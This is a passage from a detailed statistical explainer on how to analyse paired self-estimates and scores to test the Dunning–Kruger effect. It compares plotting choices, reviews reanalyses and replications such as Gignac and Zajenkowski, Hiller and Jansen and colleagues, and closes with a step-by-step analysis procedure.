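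When estimates and scores differ in spread, plotting the error against their average can make the slope steeper. In the opening five-person example, the variances are 150 for the estimates and 800 for the scores, and the covariance is 340. The slope against the average is 2 × (150 − 800) ÷ (800 + 150 + 680) = −0.80, compared with −0.575 against the score. The average varies less than the scores do, so the same errors are plotted over a narrower horizontal range.

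Equal spreads cause the opposite problem: the plot is flat whatever the correlation, because the correlation affects only the denominator of the slope. Suppose people choose their estimates at random from numbers with the same spread as the scores. Low scorers will tend to overestimate and high scorers to underestimate, but a plot against the average will show no slope. Using the average removes the shared-variable effect, but it also removes from the plot the pattern that researchers wanted to study.

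### Which question does each axis answer?

In the calibrated group described earlier, everyone reports a number halfway between the group's average and their own rough impression. The scores have a variance of 100 (SD 10), the estimates have a variance of 50 (SD 7.07), and the covariance is 50. The three slopes are:

- **Against the score:** (50 − 100) ÷ 100 = −0.5
- **Against the average:** ½ × (50 − 100) ÷ 62.5 = −0.4
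- **Against the estimate:** (50 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0

The table compares this group with others that have the same scores but report something else:

| What people report | Slope against the score | Slope against the average | Slope against the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their raw impression | 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Halfway between 70 and their impression | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
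| Always 70 | −1 | −2 | – |
| A random number, spread like the scores | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Only people who know their exact scores get a flat line on all three plots. If the line is flat on only one plot, its meaning depends on which plot it is.

Plotting the error against the score shows whether low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, which is the comparison Kruger and Dunning made. Plotting it against the estimate shows whether people who give high estimates overestimate themselves more than people who give low ones.

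Plotting the error against the average of the estimate and the score shows whether estimates vary more or less than scores. This plot is harder to use because people with the same average can have little in common. A student who scored 40 and estimated 80 has the same average, 60, as one who scored 80 and estimated 40.

In the exam study, the slope of the error is −0.65 against the score, +0.32 against the estimate and −0.44 against the average of the two. Low scorers overestimated more than high scorers, but students with high estimates also overestimated more than students with low ones. Students who estimated 10 points more than their classmates scored about 7 points more. With a correlation of 0.49, calibrated estimates would have had an SD of about 7.8 instead of 11.5. The estimates therefore varied less than the scores, but still too much given how little students knew about their own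 scores.

### Hopkins's calibrated device

Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, found the same problem with the average in a simulation of a measuring device. In the simulation, a manufacturer tests 400 people with both a cheap device and an accurate measure called the criterion. The manufacturer then fits a line that predicts the criterion from the device's raw signal, and programs the device to display the prediction. A researcher later checks the device on 400 new people.

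The device passes a regression test, because the criterion rises by 1.03 points for each point of the reading and the expected value is exactly 1. But on a plot against the average, the device seems to read too high for people with low values and too low for people with high ones. The slope on that plot is −0.19 if we subtract the criterion from the reading (Hopkins subtracts the reading from the criterion and gets +0.19).

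The device is correctly calibrated. Its readings are adjusted toward the overall mean to allow for uncertainty, as a calibrated person's estimates would be, so they vary less than the criterion does. Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, calculate that Hopkins's settings give variances of about 134 for the readings and 178 for the criterion. If the difference (reading minus criterion) is plotted against the average of the two, the expected slope is therefore −0.15. Against the criterion it would be (134 − 178) ÷ 178, or about −0.25, and against the device's own reading it would be zero. Cesana and Antonelli give a near-zero slope for the plot against "the standard", but that value fits only if the calibrated reading is on the horizontal axis.

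Hopkins concludes that researchers should abandon Bland and Altman's plot and use regression to predict the criterion from the reading. For self-assessment, this means predicting scores from estimates, which tests whether the estimates are calibrated. This answers Hopkins's question well, but it doesn't show whether low scorers overestimate themselves. The calibrated group would pass the test even though its low scorers overestimate.

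Bland and Altman replied with three colleagues in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms* (Mansournia, Waters and colleagues, 2021). They objected that Hopkins was validating a prediction model, whereas the plot is for comparing two methods of measurement. They also said that Hopkins shouldn't have used least squares, because the predictor contains measurement error.

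The first objection is fair. The second matters less, because the aim was to predict the criterion from the reading the device displays, including its error. In 2003, Bland and Altman themselves recommended regression for predicting an old method's reading from a new method's.

In *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, Batterham (2004) blames much of the dispute on confusion between tasks. Researchers may want to convert a cheap measure into the units of a better one, compare two imperfect methods, or check a method against a gold standard. Batterham thinks regression suits the cases with a known criterion, and Bland and Altman's approach may suit comparing two methods when neither is a gold standard.

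When people are asked to estimate their scores, self-assessment is closer to the gold-standard case, because the score is the quantity they are estimating rather than another measurement of it.

### Is a test score a good enough reference?

Krouwer (2008) argues in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2* for putting the standard on the horizontal axis when it is a reference method. *Bland-Altman plot*, a guide to the statistics program MedCalc, offers this as an alternative to plotting the average. Mansournia and colleagues call Krouwer's argument a "sweeping generalisation of a very narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation".

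The situation may be narrow, but the argument is right when the reference has almost no error. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two*, simulated a nearly perfect reference and a new method that followed the formula

new reading = 7 + 0.75 × true value + random error.

The new method's systematic error therefore falls by 0.25 for each extra unit of the true value. A plot against the reference gave a slope of −0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to −0.09, which includes the correct value of −0.25. The analysis based on the average showed no such trend.

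The formula for the average shows that the slope disappeared, even though the bias was real, because the two methods had equal spreads. The true values had a variance of about 52. Multiplying them by 0.75 reduced the variance to 29, but random error added 23, which brought it back to 52. The same would happen if people's estimates rose by only 0.75 points per point of score but were scattered enough to make up the missing variance.

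Taffé and colleagues also compared a smartphone app's calorie estimates from photos of meals with a dietician's figures from weighing the food. The app looked almost unbiased on a plot against the average. On a plot against the dietician's figures, it overestimated meals below about 200 kilocalories and underestimated larger ones. The dietician's scale was accurate to the gram, so measurement error on the horizontal axis can't explain much of this slope.

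One of Bland and Altman's own examples in the 2003 paper has a similar reference, birthweight, which a scale measures with very little error. Researchers estimated babies' weights by ultrasound before birth and plotted the percentage error against actual birthweight. The error fell as birthweight rose. Bland and Altman consider this plot misleading because they see no such trend on an ordinary scatter plot. But with a reference this accurate, the plot would have had no trend if the ultrasound estimates had been right on average at every birthweight. A doctor still couldn't use the trend to correct an estimate before the birth, because the actual weight isn't known yet.

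Krouwer's argument therefore applies if the question is whether people overestimated their *scores*, but if it is about their *skill*, luck on the test counts as measurement error. Taffé and colleagues suggest that the variance of the true values should be at least 100 times the variance of the error, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.99. The science literacy test has a reliability of 0.84, so its ratio is only about 5. The psychology exam in Ehrlinger and colleagues' study has an estimated reliability of 0.52, so its ratio is about 1.

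Using the average doesn't reliably fix test error either. Suppose skill has a variance of 84 and luck adds 16, so the test's reliability is 0.84. Suppose also that people at every level estimate their skill correctly on average, but with random errors of their own. The correct slope is therefore zero.

| Variance of people's own errors | Slope against the score | Slope against the average |
|---|---|---|
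| 0 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| 16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 84 | −0.16 | +0.31 |

The average gives the right answer only when people's errors are as large as the effect of luck on the test. In the last row, estimates and scores correlate at 0.65, close to the 0.60 in the science literacy data. In that row, the average creates a false slope that is steeper than the one it was supposed to remove, and in the opposite direction. Overconfident people look more skilled than they are because their high estimates raise their averages. Ranking people on a separate set of questions would give a flat line in all three rows.

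Researchers comparing two instruments usually deal with unequal errors by repeating the measurements. Cesana, Antonelli and Ferraro argue that without repeats, researchers can't separate true bias from the false bias that unequal variances produce on a plot against the average. Researchers can give people a second test, but a second self-estimate is less helpful because people will probably remember the first one.

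### Ranking people by their academic position

Another option is a horizontal axis based on neither the score nor the estimate. In their 2017 study of science literacy, Nuhfer and colleagues grouped participants by academic rank, which luck on the test can't change. The 448 novices (freshmen and sophomores) overestimated their scores by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the 69 professors underestimated theirs by 2.4. The average errors for the other ranks were also close to zero.

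The direction fits the Dunning–Kruger effect, but the 4.5-point gap is small and not statistically significant. Nuhfer and colleagues conclude that any tendency for novices to overestimate and experts to underestimate is weak in these data.

A flat line across ranks doesn't by itself show good self-knowledge. When Nuhfer and colleagues replaced the data with random numbers, every rank's average difference was again close to zero, because random scores don't depend on rank. The real comparison is informative only because professors scored much higher than novices and also rated themselves higher.

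Academic rank is a rough measure of skill. About 40% of the novices were in the bottom quarter by score, and 11% were in the top quarter. Of the professors, 74% were in the top quarter and none were in the bottom. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, novices averaged about 0.4 standard deviations below the overall average, whereas the bottom quarter averages 1.27 below. If self-ratings and scores also have equal spreads, so that the ordinary difference plot has a slope of −0.40, the average overestimate would be about 12 points in the bottom quarter but only 5 among novices. A small error among novices therefore doesn't rule out a large one among low scorers.

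Coarseness isn't the whole explanation, though, because it also reduces the gap in scores. On the same assumptions, professors scored roughly 28 points higher than novices, so the slope between the two groups is about −4.5 ÷ 28 = −0.16. This is shallower than both −0.40 and the −0.29 that would remain after correcting for test error. But with only 69 professors, the 4.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so the slope could be anywhere from zero to about −0.33. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate Dunning–Kruger effect.

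People also know their own academic rank. A professor can reasonably expect to do well on a test of scientific reasoning, but a sophomore who reasons unusually well may not know that she stands out. Self-ratings could therefore track the differences between ranks quite closely while missing most of the differences within them.

Nuhfer (2019), in *Paired Self-Assessment—Competence Measures of Academic Ranks Offer a Unique Assessment of Education*, repeated the comparison with more than 5,000 people, who estimated their scores after taking the test. Across six academic ranks, average estimates and average scores had a correlation of 0.99. But the line through these averages was less steep than Nuhfer's ideal line, which shows self-assessment improving along with knowledge. If the ideal is that estimates rise point for point with scores, then the lower ranks overestimated more than the higher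 ones, or underestimated less.

Freshmen, sophomores and juniors also didn't fall in a clear order, so rank was a poor guide to skill in the early years. At some institutions the line was nearly horizontal, which would be a slope close to −1 on a difference plot.

Nuhfer also drew random groups of 50 people from within each rank and found that 81% of the groups had an average estimate within 3 points of their average score. But if the differences between people's estimates and scores average zero and have an SD of 18.4, as in the earlier data, about 75% of such groups would be that close simply because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

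Other outside markers give slopes in the opposite direction. The figures below come from the undergraduates in the 2017 study, and the slope is the gap in average difference divided by the gap in average score:

| Groups compared | Average scores | Average differences | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in a science major / not interested | 76.1 / 63.9 | +2.5 / 0.0 | +0.20 |
| Not first-generation students / first-generation students | 75.2 / 68.0 | +2.5 / +0.6 | +0.26 |
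| English as first language / another first language | 73.8 / 63.5 | +2.3 / −1.8 | +0.40 |

In each pair, the group with the higher scores also had the higher average difference. Nuhfer and colleagues call this a slight "reverse Dunning-Kruger Effect" but consider the differences too small to interpret. The reversal may occur because these markers affect confidence as well as skill. For example, a student who plans to major in science may rate herself highly partly because she likes the subject. An outside marker avoids the shared-variable effect, but it measures how error changes with skill only if it has no separate connection to confidence.

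## Which analyses can detect a bias that depends on skill?

Plotting estimates against scores and fitting a line avoids the shared-variable effect, but it does not show why the slope is below 1 when it is. In Schimmack's simulation on the Replication Index blog, everyone is equally good at judging themselves, with a correlation of 0.6 between estimates and scores, yet the bottom quarter still overestimates by about half a standard deviation.

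Test error can also make the line shallower. Cobeta and Greenberg gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 Americans and asked them how many out of 100 people of their own age and gender they would beat. Estimates rose only slightly with measured IQ. But the tasks had an estimated correlation of 0.75 with general intelligence, which implies a reliability of about 0.56. Even if self-estimates had risen point for point with real intelligence, the line's slope would have been only about 0.56. Cobeta and Greenberg concluded that they couldn't tell how much of the pattern was real.

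To look for the special lack of insight that Kruger and Dunning proposed, researchers need to check whether the line bends and whether the points scatter more at one end.

### Two tests beyond the slope

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed a test for each. They take the hypothesis to be that less able people assess their ability less accurately.

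The Glejser test, which comes from econometrics, looks for unequal scatter (heteroscedasticity):

1. Fit a straight line to estimates against scores.
2. Find each person's regression residual and drop its sign, so that −3.5 becomes 3.5.
3. Correlate these absolute residuals with the scores.

A negative correlation between the absolute residuals and the scores means that low scorers are more scattered around the line, which Gignac and Zajenkowski count as evidence for the effect. In the opening five-person example, the absolute residuals are 2.0, 1.5, 0.0, 3.5 and 3.0. Their correlation with the scores is +0.46, so the high scorers are more scattered, but five people are far too few to conclude anything.

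The other test adds a quadratic term to the line:

estimate = a + bx + cx².

The slope of this curve at a score of x is b + 2cx. If c is positive, the curve gets steeper as scores rise, so estimates rise more per point of score among high scorers than among low scorers. For the five people, c is about 0.0027, and the slope rises from 0.21 at a score of 20 to 0.64 at a score of 100. The curve explains 98.5% of the variation in estimates, compared with 96.3% for the straight line. With five people, an improvement of that size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.24).

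The two tests look for different things, so they can disagree, as they do here:

| What low scorers do | Glejser correlation | Quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their scores as closely as everyone else | 0 | 0 |
| Give more erratic estimates around the same line | Negative | 0 |
| Give estimates that hardly change with their scores | About 0 | Positive |
| All give the same estimate | Positive | Positive |

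### What the intelligence study found

Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both tests to 929 people from the general community. Participants rated their own intelligence by marking one of 25 columns, arranged in five groups labelled from "very low" to "very high". They then took the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern.

The researchers converted both results to an IQ scale. Self-ratings averaged 123.8 with an SD of 14.2, and measured IQs averaged 101.7 with an SD of 11.6. These figures and the published t value of 43.0 for the difference imply a correlation of about 0.28 and a slope of about 0.34. A difference plot would therefore have a slope of about −0.66.

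The Glejser correlation was −0.05, not significantly different from zero (95% interval roughly −0.11 to +0.01). The relation between self-ratings and measured IQ was almost perfectly linear. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the effect may be much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

They also wrote that people mispredicted their intelligence to a degree that was "equal across the whole spectrum". That doesn't follow from the Glejser test, which measures distance from the fitted line and not from the identity line. The scatter around the fitted line was about equal across IQ levels, but the average error wasn't. On their own scale, the line predicts a self-rating of about 116 for someone with an IQ of 80, which is 36 points too high, and about 130 for someone with an IQ of 120, which is only 10 points too high.

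### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A straight line with a slope below 1 and even scatter satisfies Kruger and Dunning's first, comparative prediction, so neither of the new tests can refute that prediction. The tests address the further claim that low scorers have less insight.

Even for that claim, the Glejser test is of doubtful use, because scatter measures inconsistency, not bias. If everyone who scored 20 said exactly 60, they would all be badly wrong with no scatter. Scatter also doesn't rise steadily as people's information gets worse. In the calibrated groups described earlier, estimates at any given score have an SD of 5 when people's impressions have an error SD of 10, 4 when the error SD is 20, and zero when people have no information.

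Gignac later preferred the quadratic test. According to *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, he noted in his 2022 study of financial literacy that absolute residuals don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

A quadratic term is more relevant because it shows whether self-estimates rise less with performance among low scorers. But this could happen for reasons other than poor insight, such as a test that measures low skill badly.

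### From 25 columns to an IQ scale

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings into IQs. They assigned the 25 columns IQs of 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 160, so someone who marks column 20 gets an IQ of 135, at the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks such a person probably means something like "better than about 80% of people", which is an IQ of about 112.

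Hiller suggested treating the columns as percentiles and converting those to IQs with a bell curve:

| Column marked | Gignac and Zajenkowski's IQ | Hiller's IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 95.4 |
| 13 | 100 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 115 | 104.6 |
| 19 | 130 | 109.7 |
| 22 | 145 | 116.2 |
| 25 | 160 | 130.8 |

A LessWrong post, *the dunning kruger of disproving dunning kruger*, makes the same criticism and redoes the quartile chart in percentiles. On the IQ scale, even the top quarter overestimated itself. Percentiles produce the familiar Dunning–Kruger chart, in which the bottom quarter was at about the 14th percentile and rated itself at about the 62nd, while the top quarter was at about the 84th and rated itself at about the 70th.

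The criticism is persuasive for the chart, which depends on the gap between self-ratings and measured IQs, but it matters much less for the two tests. Multiplying every self-rating by 5 and adding 35 stretches the residuals but doesn't change their correlation with the scores, or how much a quadratic term improves the fit. As Gignac and Zajenkowski noted, the raw column numbers give the same results. Hiller argues that the coding hid the effect by shrinking the errors of low scorers and inflating those of high scorers, but neither test uses those errors, which are differences between estimates and scores.

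The spacing of the columns could still matter. Hiller's version puts the top columns much further apart than the middle ones, and the average mark was about 18, so this spacing should spread out the ratings of high scorers and bend the curve upward. That would make the quadratic test somewhat more favourable to Kruger and Dunning and the Glejser test less favourable.

*Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports what happened when researchers reanalysed the data with Hiller's conversion. They again found no evidence for the hypothesis.

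Hiller's more general point still holds despite this result. Whether a line is straight depends on the units, and nobody has shown that the steps on a self-rating scale are equal. Percentiles, which Hiller recommends, don't fully solve this, because equal steps in percentile are unequal steps in score. Asking people to estimate their test score, which Hiller also accepts, avoids the conversion between percentiles and scores.

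Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) responded to Gignac and Zajenkowski with a replication. Participants rated their intelligence relative to others their age on a six-point scale, and answered "How intelligent are you?" on a four-point scale. The researchers standardised the two answers, added them, and rescaled the total to an average of 100 and an SD of 15. Clearer Thinking, the website that published Cobeta and Greenberg's study, lists the replication among those that found limited support for the effect.

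Hiller doubts this conversion too. The conversion also removes any general optimism, because it sets the average self-rating to 100. Dunkel told Hiller that leaving the data untransformed would be the easiest and most valid method.

### How many people does the quadratic test need?

A bend is hard to detect when estimates barely follow scores at any level, because the slope is already small and can't fall much at the low end. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and the slope rises steadily from zero at two standard deviations below the average score to twice its average value at two standard deviations above. That is a large difference in insight, but the quadratic term explains only r² ÷ 8 of the variation in estimates, where r is the ordinary correlation between scores and estimates.

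| Correlation of estimates with scores (r) | Variation explained by the bend | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 6,200 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1,500 |
| 0.28 | 1.0% | 730 |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 320 |
| 0.6 | 4.5% | 100 |

Gignac and Zajenkowski's study had 929 people and a correlation of 0.28, which gave it almost a 90% chance of detecting a bend of this size. Its null result is good evidence against a bend that large, but not against a smaller one. They suggested a minimum sample of 200, which would give only about a 30% chance of detecting the same bend at the same correlation.

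### Four kinds of intelligence

*Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) applied both tests to data from 281 people aged 18 to 40, most of them university students. Participants saw a graph of how IQs are distributed and placed themselves on a slider from 55 to 145, so their estimates were already on the IQ scale. They then took three 20-question tests of verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence, and the researchers averaged the scores to measure general intelligence.

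| Kind of intelligence | Correlation | Slope of the difference plot | Bottom quarter's error | Top quarter's error | Glejser correlation | Extra variation explained by the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.25 | −0.74 | +8.3 | −8.2 | −0.06 | 0.2% |
| Verbal | 0.10 | −0.89 | +7.2 | −11.4 | −0.17 | 1.8% |
| Numerical | 0.40 | −0.63 | +1.1 | −18.0 | +0.04 | 1.5% |
| Spatial | 0.29 | −0.79 | +14.0 | −16.1 | +0.03 | 0.0% |

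Hofer and colleagues found the usual quartile pattern for every kind of intelligence except numerical, where the bottom quarter estimated their scores about correctly and everyone else underestimated theirs. The difference plot for numerical intelligence still slopes down, but the whole line is lower because participants underestimated their numerical IQ by about 10 points on average, which puts its left end near zero.

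Only verbal intelligence had a significant Glejser correlation. The quadratic term was significant for verbal and numerical intelligence by the ordinary test, but both intervals included zero when the researchers resampled their data. The quadratic term for numerical intelligence also stopped being significant when they removed one participant.

The verbal result is weaker than it looks. The published figures imply that the curve reaches its lowest point at a verbal IQ of about 100, so people at 80 would rate themselves slightly higher than people at 100. The formula itself could cause this, since a quadratic curve can't level off and stay level. The verbal test was also the least reliable of the three, with a reliability of 0.65, compared with 0.86 for the numerical test and 0.78 for the spatial one.

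The null results are also weak evidence. With 281 people, the chance of detecting the bend described above would be about 44% for spatial intelligence and only 9% for verbal intelligence. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that the sample also contained few low performers.

### Brick, tyre, pen and can

*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* covers two studies, with 425 and 317 people. Participants thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Five or six raters scored each idea from 0 to 4, and each person's result was the average score of their three best ideas. Before and after the task, participants rated their own creativity from 0 to 100, both in general and compared with other people.

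Quartile charts showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern in all eight comparisons. In the first study, the bottom quarter's general self-rating before the task was 31 points above its percentile, and the top quarter's was 31 points below. The general ratings measured agreement with "I can come up with creative ideas", so subtracting a percentile from them has no clear meaning. The Glejser and quadratic tests avoid this problem because they don't require the two measures to be in the same units.

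The Glejser correlations were small but all negative (asterisks mark the ones that the researchers counted as significant):

| Self-rating | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In general, before the task | −0.09 | −0.13* |
| Compared with others, before | −0.13* | −0.09 |
| In general, after the task | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Compared with others, after | −0.10* | −0.12* |

Only the comparison with others after the task was significant in both studies. The quadratic term was significant in one of the eight analyses, the comparison with others before the task in Study 1, but Study 2 did not replicate this result.

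The researchers conclude that support for the effect is weak, but they allow that less creative people may judge themselves slightly less consistently. They note that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take more than 780 people. The quadratic tests had even less power. Correlations between self-ratings and creativity ranged from 0.14 to 0.31. At a correlation of 0.2, the chance of detecting the bend described above would be about 32% in the first study and 25% in the second.

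The creativity scores also had low reliability (0.53 and 0.69). Low reliability flattens the line, and the researchers point out that reliability tends to be lower at the extremes. If reliability is 0.8 in the middle of the scale but 0.4 at the bottom, estimates that rise by 0.6 points for each point of skill would appear to rise by about 0.48 in the middle and 0.24 at the bottom. The line would bend even though everyone had the same insight into their own skill.

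### Modelling what people know about their answers

Jansen and colleagues built the two competing explanations into one model. Each person has a chance p of getting a question right and a chance ε (epsilon) of misjudging whether they did. The chance that they *think* they got it right is then

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

If ε is 0.4, someone who gets 80% of questions right will think they got 56% right, and someone who gets 30% right will think they got 46% right. A 50-point gap in actual scores becomes a 10-point gap in estimated scores. At ε = 0.5, judging an answer is no better than tossing a coin. The model also allows for lucky guesses.

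The simpler version assumes that ε is the same for everyone, while the second assumes that it falls steadily as the share of correct answers rises, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation implies. The versions differ most at extreme scores, so Jansen and colleagues needed very large samples. Their earlier conference paper, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had found only weak support for a link between skill and insight. From pilot studies with 250 people each, they calculated that even with 4,000 participants, only 82% to 85% of simulated studies would favour the second version.

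Participants recruited online took the closest available versions of the original 20-question grammar and logic tests and estimated their score after each one. The typical miss in the table is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's prediction and a person's estimate.

| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score | 10.2 | 9.5 |
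| Average estimate | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| ε if it is the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| ε if it depends on score (none right to all right) | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| Typical miss, same ε for everyone | 3.76 questions | 3.97 questions |
| Typical miss, ε depends on score | 3.74 questions | 3.94 questions |

The second version was ahead by 29 points for grammar and 49 for logic on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra complexity. Researchers usually call a lead of more than 10 very strong evidence. A quadratic curve also fitted the data better than a straight line in both studies. The bend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is so small that allowing for it improved predictions of any one person's estimate by only two or three hundredths of a question.

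The fit also doesn't establish that low performers misjudge their answers more often. Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's estimates of their total scores, whereas McIntosh and colleagues measured insight directly from confidence in each answer. Jansen and colleagues also note that changing how firmly people hold their prior beliefs about their ability produces similar patterns. So the results show that low scorers' estimates respond less to their scores, but lower sensitivity to errors is only one possible reason.

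Guessing can also flatten the line at low scores. Each question had five options, so someone who guessed every answer would average 4 out of 20. If scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 5% of people in the grammar study and 8% in the logic study scored 4 or less. Score differences between people who only guess are due entirely to luck, so we would expect the line to be nearly flat in that range even if everyone had equal insight.

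### How many people does the bend affect?

*Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) proposes a way to measure the size of the bend instead of only testing whether it exists. The method fits a straight line and a smooth curve (LOESS, which is closely related to the smoother described earlier). The gap between them at a low score measures the extra overestimation there, and the number of people with such scores measures how common it is.

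Gignac simulated data that contained a plausible effect. In those data, people with an IQ of 55 overestimated their IQ by an extra 20 points, and people with an IQ of 70 by an extra 7 points. Only 0.14% of people have IQs of 55 or lower, and 2.3% have IQs of 70 or lower.

Gignac then analysed two real samples of about 3,500 people each, who had taken tests of grammar and logical reasoning. (The sample sizes and test topics match those of Jansen and colleagues' studies.) The extra overestimation reached at most 7 to 9 percentile points and affected only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people per sample, all of whom had scored no better than chance. Reliability at the extremes was only about 0.40, so even this small effect may not reflect a difference in insight.

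This is strong evidence that a special deficit among low performers, if it exists, explains little of the familiar chart. The method counts only what the curve adds to the straight line, which already includes most of the bottom group's overestimate, so the result doesn't mean that only 0.2% of people overestimate themselves.

### A British cohort and other recent studies

Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) report the most favourable recent result for the effect in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. They used a British study that has followed people since birth, and combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability. For self-assessment, they combined participants' views at ages 10 and 16 of their own school performance and cleverness. They repeated Gignac and Zajenkowski's analyses and those of Dunkel's team, and found the effect.

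Using 18 tests helps because luck on any one test matters much less. But the self-ratings were not estimates of those test results, so a bend might partly reflect how the rating scale is spaced, as Hiller warned. Relative to each other, men overestimated and women underestimated their abilities, but the Dunning–Kruger effect did not differ by gender.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) used a computational model to study 246 people who solved 20 law-school admission problems with AI help. The Dunning-Kruger effect, which researchers usually find on such problems, disappeared. This would make sense if the AI's help weakened the link between people's own skill and their scores, but it doesn't show what causes the effect when people work alone.

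Researchers still use the older method. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* treats larger overestimates at low performance as a sign of the effect, but an ordinary slope below 1 can produce this pattern without a bend.

### A procedure for paired scores and estimates

The worked example below uses Coutinho and colleagues' quiz. Its results are approximate because they come from the published averages, and calculating them exactly would require the full data.

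1. **Plot estimates against scores, with one point per person.** Both should be in the same units. Add the identity line, a fitted line and a smooth curve. Scores belong on the horizontal axis if the aim is to compare low scorers with high scorers.

2. **Report the average difference and b, with intervals.** For the quiz, these are +10.7 points and 0.35 (95% interval for b 0.30 to 0.40), so b is clearly above 0 and clearly below 1.

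3. **Correct for test error if the question is about skill.** If the quiz had a reliability of 0.7 and students knew nothing about their luck, b would be 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.50. A second set of questions is better than an assumed reliability.

4. **Check for a bend.** Add a quadratic term and report the curve's slope at a low score and a high one, not just a p-value. Then repeat the analysis without people who scored at chance level, and without the few most extreme scores. The quiz data have no visible bend, since a straight line fits all four quarters closely.

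5. **Check the scatter.** If there is a bend, measure the residuals from the curve, because residuals from a straight line would mix up the two. After allowing for the slope, the students' estimates had an SD of about 11.0 in the bottom quarter and 8.1 in the top quarter. The Glejser correlation would be about −0.12, which is statistically significant with 653 people.

6. **Look for other causes of unequal scatter.** The top quarter's estimates averaged 86, close to the limit of 100. Cutting off estimates at 100 would reduce an SD of 10 to about 9.2, so the limit explains part of the narrowing but probably not all of it. A censored model can estimate this more precisely.

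7. **Measure insight directly if a bend or unequal scatter remains.** Ask people how confident they are in each answer, and check whether low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. For the quiz, this could show whether the weaker students' more scattered estimates came from poorer insight or from something else, such as some students not taking the question seriously.
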